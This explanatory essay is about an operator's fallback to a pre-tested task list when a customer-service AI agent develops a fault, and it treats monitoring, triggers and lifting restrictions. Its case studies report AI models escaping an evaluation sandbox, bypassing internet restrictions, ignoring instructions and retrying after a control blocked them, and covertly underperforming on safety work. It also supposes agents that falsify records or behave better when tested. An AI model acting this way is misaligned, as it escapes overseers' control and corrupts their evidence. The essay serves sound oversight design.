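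Averages are a poor guide to staffing on the day of the fault. On the day of the double charges, the gate would divert about 6,890 requests, which would take 86 shifts to handle. Few retailers could find that many people at a few hours' notice.

Waymo, a robotaxi company, had an overload of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and had its cars pull over.

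Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company later told a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but it wouldn't say how many cars had stalled. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, described the episode to Fortune (2025) as an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent software failure in the cars.

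Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty for some 3,000 cars. That ratio of about one to 43 can work well when cars need help at different times. If a tenth of the cars needed help at once, the 70 workers would have 300 requests to handle.

### Whether people can still do the work

Staff can take over only if they still know how to do the job. If the agent has answered nearly every message for two years, some of the 27 people on shift may never have dealt with a stolen account.

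The evidence on skill loss comes mainly from medicine, and it conflicts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who began using an AI aid that spots growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas, which can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures without the aid before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods and wasn't randomized, so a change in the patients could explain part of the fall.

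*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of an AI aid. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before using the aid and 27.2% after its removal. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the result is compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding such a polyp to a 12% rise. The less experienced doctors showed no significant lasting change either.

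In both studies, the doctors kept performing the procedure themselves. The retailer's staff might stop doing the work altogether, so they could plausibly lose more skill.

To keep staff in practice, the retailer could give them a random 200 of the 2,000 off-list requests on an ordinary day. At six minutes each, this would take 20 hours, or two and a half shifts. The retailer would also learn how often staff get these requests wrong, which it needs to know before assuming they do better than the agent.

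The retailer should also hold full drills, in which it restricts the agent to the 40 tasks for a day and measures how long customers wait and how many errors staff make. Small drills can give false confidence. Waymo says its confirmation checks had worked in smaller power failures, but this didn't show they would work when a third of a city lost power.

### Pressure to widen the list

A serious objection to the whole strategy is that a growing queue will push the operator to approve untested tasks. Suppose 2,700 customers are waiting on the fifth day. A manager notices that adding about 70 of the more common off-list tasks would remove 540 requests a day from the queue and stop it growing. Testing them would take about 210,000 runs, so the manager approves them untested. If the agent fails on 5% of these requests, the new tasks add 27 failures a day to the 12.8 that the restricted mode already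 produces. They could add far more if the fault affects them.

An operator who weighs the tradeoffs carefully can still be tempted to let the AI handle requests outside the list. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models the harm from delay as a curve that gets steeper as the queue grows. Each additional case sent to a person then adds at least as much harm as the last, so letting the AI do more looks increasingly attractive.

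*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that automates the change. When there are too few reviewers, the system raises the error rate it allows so that fewer cases need review. Its operator at least knows the new error target, whereas the manager who approves 70 untested tasks does not know what error rate to expect.

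Waymo's response to the power failure can look like a result of the same pressure. The company said its confirmation rules dated from its cautious early deployment, and it was changing them so cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". The change may well be an improvement, since the cars also receive more information about power failures. But Waymo's account doesn't describe any tests of the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the new rules are as safe as the old ones.

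The best protection is to decide beforehand what happens when the queue is full. *SARC* recommends adding staff, sending them fewer kinds of cases, or blocking actions by default. It warns against allowing actions whenever no reviewer is available, because that would remove the check when demand is highest. The retailer could, for example, stop accepting non-urgent questions once the wait reaches one working day, and tell customers when to try again.

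It also helps if the manager responsible for waiting times can't add entries to the list. The retailer can prepare spare entries, such as one that passes on a notice from staff, before any fault occurs and test them with the rest. An entry written during an outage should go through the same tests as any other.

Staff face the same pressure as the manager. With 20 shifts, they could stop the queue from growing by spending four and a half minutes on each request instead of six, even if their decisions got worse. *Flow-by-Flow* therefore sets the workload cap using records of how error rates rise as people do more each day, and checks the cap by planting errors for reviewers to find.

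If delaying a request would cause more harm than the agent's likely mistakes, an untested action may be the lesser evil. For example, the agent could freeze a stolen account, which staff can easily unfreeze. An operator should identify such cases in advance, because a manager with 2,700 people waiting cannot easily judge which requests are real emergencies.

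## Switching to the list after a fault, and lifting the restriction

Suppose a program that compares bank payments with orders shows that the retailer's agent has been charging customers twice for exchanges. The agent's case notes record only one charge each time. Nobody knows yet whether the fault is in the payment tool, the software around the model or the model itself. The retailer has to decide what the agent may do while engineers look for the cause.

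### What sets off the switch

A good trigger doesn't depend on the agent's account of its own work. Here the bank's records showed the problem, which anyone relying on the agent's notes would have missed. Other useful triggers include a tool that fails its regular check, a warning from the model's supplier, and a rise in the errors staff find in audits.

If a number of errors triggers the switch, the retailer has to choose that number. Suppose staff check 200 random approved requests a day and the agent normally fails on 0.1% of them. They will find two or more errors by chance about once every 57 days, and three or more about once every two and a half years. If a fault raises the failure rate to 2%, a threshold of two errors has a 91% chance of catching it on any given day, and a threshold of three has a 76% chance. A false alarm makes 2,000 off-list customers find help elsewhere for a day,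 so the lower threshold makes sense only if an extra day of the fault would do more harm than several false alarms a year.

Some warnings are too scattered to count. In July 2026, several OpenAI models got out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One team had seen signs of trouble in late May, but OpenAI reported that their significance was not apparent to the leaders handling the July response. The retailer could reduce this risk by having one person read every odd report about the agent, whether from the fraud team, the warehouse or a customer.

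Staff also need a deadline for assessing an alert. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's new rules require a pause if staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Without such a rule, the agent keeps working for as long as people disagree about what the alert means.

### Who may order it

Restricting the agent should take less authority than releasing it, because a duty manager who restricts it by mistake makes some customers wait, while a mistaken release could let the fault affect all 10,000 of the next day's requests. At OpenAI, the safety, security and research teams receive the alerts and are responsible for pausing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The retailer could similarly allow its fraud analysts and the program that compares payments with orders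 to restrict the agent. The agent should not be able to change the mode, and the switch should work without the agent's model, which may be the faulty part.

How much of the process to automate depends on the suspected cause of the fault. For accidents, such as automated systems interacting too fast for people to follow, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. When an AI system is working against its operators, the paper recommends deliberate steps that people authorize and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

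Gruetzemacher is concerned with catastrophes that might require shutting down data centres or power stations, but the retailer can use the same distinction. If a payment tool stops responding, a program can remove the entries that use it and restore them when the tool works again. If the agent may have falsified its notes, a program can still restrict it immediately. But people should decide whether to shut it down and when to lift the restriction, because an agent that falsifies records could also falsely appear to have recovered.

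### Work already under way

If requests arrive evenly through the day and each takes six minutes, about 42 are in progress when the switch happens. If the agent has not yet changed any records for a request, the software can close the conversation and send the request through the gate again. Approved requests then start over under their list entries, and the rest go to staff.

If an exchange has stopped halfway, the separate program that restores the old order should get the completed steps from a log the agent can't edit, because the agent's notes are wrong about the charges that staff need to reverse.

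The retailer also has refunds in its overnight queue. It should hold them and check each one against current records before paying, since staff may have already refunded some of the same customers by hand. An ordinary outage at OpenAI illustrates the danger. A protective circuit breaker had paused part of the system that assigns computers to models, while other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the circuit breaker was released, all the queued changes took effect at once and took several of the programs that run the models out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes.

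### Rehearsing the switch

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that industry and government experts ranked incident-response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness. An untested playbook can still fail in a real incident, so the retailer should occasionally send a false alert without warning the people on duty. It can then measure how long the agent keeps accepting off-list requests, and check whether every interrupted case reaches somebody and whether the return to normal service releases anything it shouldn't.

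A few successful drills prove little, because by the run-count formula ten in a row rule out only a failure rate above 26% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59. The retailer can run the technical part of the drill weekly on a copy of the service and reach 59 in a little over a year. It has to rehearse people's decisions separately, including at night, when the manager authorized to release the agent may be asleep.

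### Which test results still count

After the switch, the retailer has to decide which of the 40 entries it still trusts. The answer depends on what might be broken:

| What is in doubt | Entries affected | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The payment tool | Those that use it | Test results for all other entries |
| The gate | All of them | The agent's results on approved tasks, but not the estimate of how many off-list requests get through |
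| The agent's instructions or surrounding software | Those that share the faulty part | Results for entries that don't use it |
| The model's training or motives | Possibly all of them | Limits that other software enforces, such as the £50 refund ceiling |

Suppose six entries use the payment system and together receive 900 requests a day. Removing them leaves 34 entries and 7,100 requests, which lowers coverage on an ordinary day from 80% to 71%. If the payment tool caused the double charges, removing these entries is a good response. The false notes are more worrying, because they could come from a fault in the model that affects parcel tracking as much as payments.

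A fault of this kind may not follow any boundary the retailer recognises. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI, describes one in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI researchers found that their model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when they presented coding tasks as safety research, and about 16% when they presented matching tasks as work on capabilities. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic.

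An operator could not tell from a record of the tools behind each entry which tasks such a fault affects, because the difference lay in how the researchers described the work. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. Operators might easily add the same instruction during an emergency, so they should write the restricted mode's instructions in advance and test the entries with them.

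### Updating on a fault that tests cannot detect

A fault in the model would be a common-cause fault, meaning a single defect that can make many separately tested tasks fail. Suppose that before the incident there was a 1% chance of such a fault, and that tests can't detect it, perhaps because the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose also that double charges with false notes are 50 times as likely if the fault exists as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the fault is now

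$$\frac{0.01 \times 50}{0.01 \times 50 + 0.99 \times 1} = \frac{0.5}{1.49} \approx 34\%$$

If the fault makes the agent fail on 2% of listed tasks instead of 0.1%, the expected failure rate before the incident was

$$0.99 \times 0.1\% + 0.01 \times 2\% \approx 0.12\%$$

and afterwards it is

$$0.664 \times 0.1\% + 0.336 \times 2\% \approx 0.74\%$$

The expected rate is six times as high, although no test result has changed. Repeating the tests would not show whether the agent has the fault, because it passes them either way.

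At 8,000 requests a day, a 0.74% failure rate gives an expected average of 59 failures a day, but the agent has a 66% chance of failing about 8 times a day and a 34% chance of failing about 160 times a day. Having 40 tasks on the list doesn't reduce the risk of the higher failure rate, since the same defect affects them all.

Even so, the retailer may be right to keep some tasks running. An unanswered request on the list costs the customer £1 on average, so by the earlier comparison, refusing is better only if a failure costs more than £1 divided by the failure rate. That threshold was about £840 before the incident and is now about £136. If the fault were certain, the threshold would be £50, the same as the cap on a refund. A task with a hard cap on losses can therefore stay on the list when a fault is much more likely than would be acceptable for a task without one.

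Staff can lower the estimated probability of the fault again by checking random requests from the restricted service and finding no errors. Each clean result is slightly more likely without the fault than with it, by a factor of 0.999/0.98, so 204 in a row bring the probability back to about 1%. Staff could collect that many in a day, but the method works only if the fault causes errors at a steady rate of 2%. It would probably miss a model that misbehaves only when a large sum is at stake.

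The 1% is the weakest number in the calculation, because nobody has measured how common such faults are. If we start from 0.1% instead, the same incident raises the probability to 5% and the expected failure rate to 0.19%. If we start from 5%, it raises them to 72% and 1.5%. The calculation can't settle whether to trust the agent, but it shows that a manager who says "all the tests still pass" also needs to explain why the fault was so unlikely to begin with.

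### Falling back to a different system

Suppose the retailer also has a backup agent, built on another company's model with separate tool software, that fails on 0.5% of the listed tasks. On an ordinary day it is a poor substitute, because the main agent's expected failure rate is only 0.12%. After the incident, the main agent's expected failure rate is 0.74%, so the backup is better. The backup becomes the better choice once the probability of a hidden fault in the main agent exceeds about 21%.

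This assumes that the backup can't have the same fault. If the fault would add 1.9 percentage points to either agent's failure rate, the backup remains better only if the chance that it shares the main agent's fault is below about 37%. A second copy of the same model would be above that threshold, and a different model trained on the same flawed data might be too.

Engineers face a similar problem when they estimate how much of a capability several sensors supply together. Ferreira and Fallahi use a formula in which two sensors that each supply 90% of a capability together supply $1 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 99\%$. They warn that failures with a common cause need separate treatment. In fog, for instance, two cameras may be little better than one. They cite work on combining cameras, radar and laser sensors, which tend to fail under different conditions.

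A backup agent has to pass the same tests, which takes another 119,800 runs (2,995 for each of 40 tasks). Using an ordinary program for simple tasks, such as looking up a parcel's location, takes less effort. For tasks that need a model, an independent backup is most useful when the operator suspects deception.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI has described two recent pauses of its own models. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave it to a limited group of staff and monitored it. The model once published a result on a public website, despite instructions to share it only inside the company. Another time, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and kept trying after a control had blocked it. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured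 such behaviour.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. When engineers then replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

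Replaying old failures is a sensible first check, but it is weak grounds for lifting the restriction. OpenAI gave no figures for the replay and noted that the model might not attempt the same action twice. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz praised the company for pausing and publishing the details. He also questioned whether better monitoring and memory dealt with the underlying problem, if the model would ignore restrictions whenever that helped it finish a task.

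The September pause was broader. During a training run, a model that should have had no access to the live internet managed to send questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's report. The automatic stop did not work as expected, which caused confusion about whether to end the run. A person stopped the run about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, five times the 30 minutes in OpenAI's August rule.

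OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its safety case, the argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. Once the first assumption failed, the safety case no longer supported other runs that relied on the same network controls, even if their models had done nothing wrong. The retailer removes all six payment entries for the same reason.

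News reports give different dates for the incident. A syndicated report on NDTV put it on 2 September. OpenAI's statement of 23 October, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces, gives 20 September and says that training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports an 11-day pause, which fits the later date. The company stopped the affected run first and decided on the wider pause afterwards, so most of the paused work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

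OpenAI had said it would resume training only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and made further attempts to break its own defences. It assigned teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses. Business Standard reports that the agents found flaws in almost all the remaining services that connected the training systems to the outside, and that these flaws gave them limited internet access. OpenAI said that none of the routes was easy to exploit without its monitors noticing. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, giving the models a stored copy of the web instead of live internet access. It said it would not resume training the model that had caused the incident.

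NDTV reported that three weeks after the restart, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. It didn't specify how serious the vulnerabilities were or whether they existed on 1 October. An operator can meet its own conditions for lifting the restriction and still have faults that only outsiders will find, so it should ask outside evaluators to examine the system first.

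OpenAI did not use an approved list in either pause. It restricted who could use a model in the July case and what its models could reach in the September one, but within those limits the models could still attempt untested tasks. The cases are evidence about triggers, failed stops and conditions for return, but not about whether pre-tested tasks remain safe after a fault.

The nearest thing to a task list came after the Hugging Face incident in July. OpenAI paused its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

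### When to lift the restriction

At the retailer, engineers eventually find that the payment system sometimes failed to reply. The surrounding software then repeated the charge without marking it as a repeat, and deleted the first attempt from the record the agent read. The agent wrote false notes because it relied on that record.

Once the engineers have found a plausible cause, they should confirm it by reproducing the fault. Blocking the payment system's reply in a test should produce both the double charge and the false note before the repair, and neither after it. If the test confirms the cause, the incident is about as likely without a hidden fault in the model as with one, so the probability of such a fault falls from 34% back to about 1%. If there is still a 10% chance that the explanation is wrong, the probability is $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 34\% \approx 4\%$. Reproducing the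 fault does far more to restore trust in the model than repeating tests that it would pass with or without a hidden fault.

The restriction itself may have stopped the alarms, so the retailer shouldn't lift it just because they have stopped. Gruetzemacher makes this point about AI systems that escape control, arguing that if people relax containment before removing the threat, they recreate the conditions that made containment necessary. If engineers can't find the cause, the retailer should replace the suspect component before returning to full service. If that component is the model, the retailer should put a different model through the tests.

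The retailer then has to retest whatever the fault or the repair affected. Retesting the six payment entries at 2,995 runs each takes 17,970 runs, and the new tests should include lost replies from the payment system. If the repair changed only the payment software, the results for the other 34 entries remain valid. If engineers also rewrote the agent's general instructions, all 40 entries need new tests.

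Repairing the payment software doesn't make the off-list tasks safe, because nobody tested them before the incident. Returning to full service means again accepting the earlier 5% failure rate on those tasks. A named manager who isn't responsible for waiting times should make that decision afresh after seeing the evidence. The retailer should write down the conditions for lifting the restriction before any fault occurs. OpenAI plans to keep its models off the live internet during training until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company didn't say what those safeguards would look like. An operator under commercial pressure can decide at any time that it has met such a vague condition.

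The return should also happen in stages. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and its safeguards. The retailer could first restore the payment entries for 5% of customers, which gives 45 requests a day. Staff would need four days to check 149 of them, enough to rule out a failure rate of 2%. If the agent were failing at that rate, about three customers would experience an error during the check, compared with 18 on one day of full use. The retailer can then widen access to a quarter of customers, then to all of them, and restore the off-list tasks in the same way.

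Some safeguards should stay in place after the restriction ends, though they require extra computing or staff time. Fortune reports that OpenAI expected its August controls to add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training. The retailer might have to keep spending a few staff hours a day comparing payments with the agent's notes.

### New entries and expired evidence

An incident also gives the retailer material for new entries. The 5,000 customers who wrote in about the double charges supplied real messages for testing a task such as "explain a duplicate charge and say when the refund will arrive". The new task needs the same tests as any other entry, including tests in combination with existing tasks. Adding a 41st task creates 81 new ordered pairs, but the retailer needs to test only those that share data.

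A new version of the model voids the test results for all 40 existing entries, and repeating the tests takes 119,800 runs. If the supplier changes the model four times a year, that comes to 479,200 runs annually. The retailer can reduce the work by keeping one version for as long as the supplier allows. After a change to a tool, only the entries that use it need retesting, provided the list of dependencies is accurate.

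Changes in the environment, such as a courier's new tracking codes, are harder to notice. Since no single event marks when a test result stops being true, each entry should have an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel it early.

The restricted mode may go unused for a year while conditions change. To keep its evidence current, the retailer could send a random 1% of approved requests through it every day, using the same gate, tools and instructions as in an emergency. That would give 80 real requests a day, so staff could check 2,995 in 38 days. If an entry's evidence has expired when a fault occurs, the retailer should leave that entry out of the restricted mode and send customers with those requests to staff.
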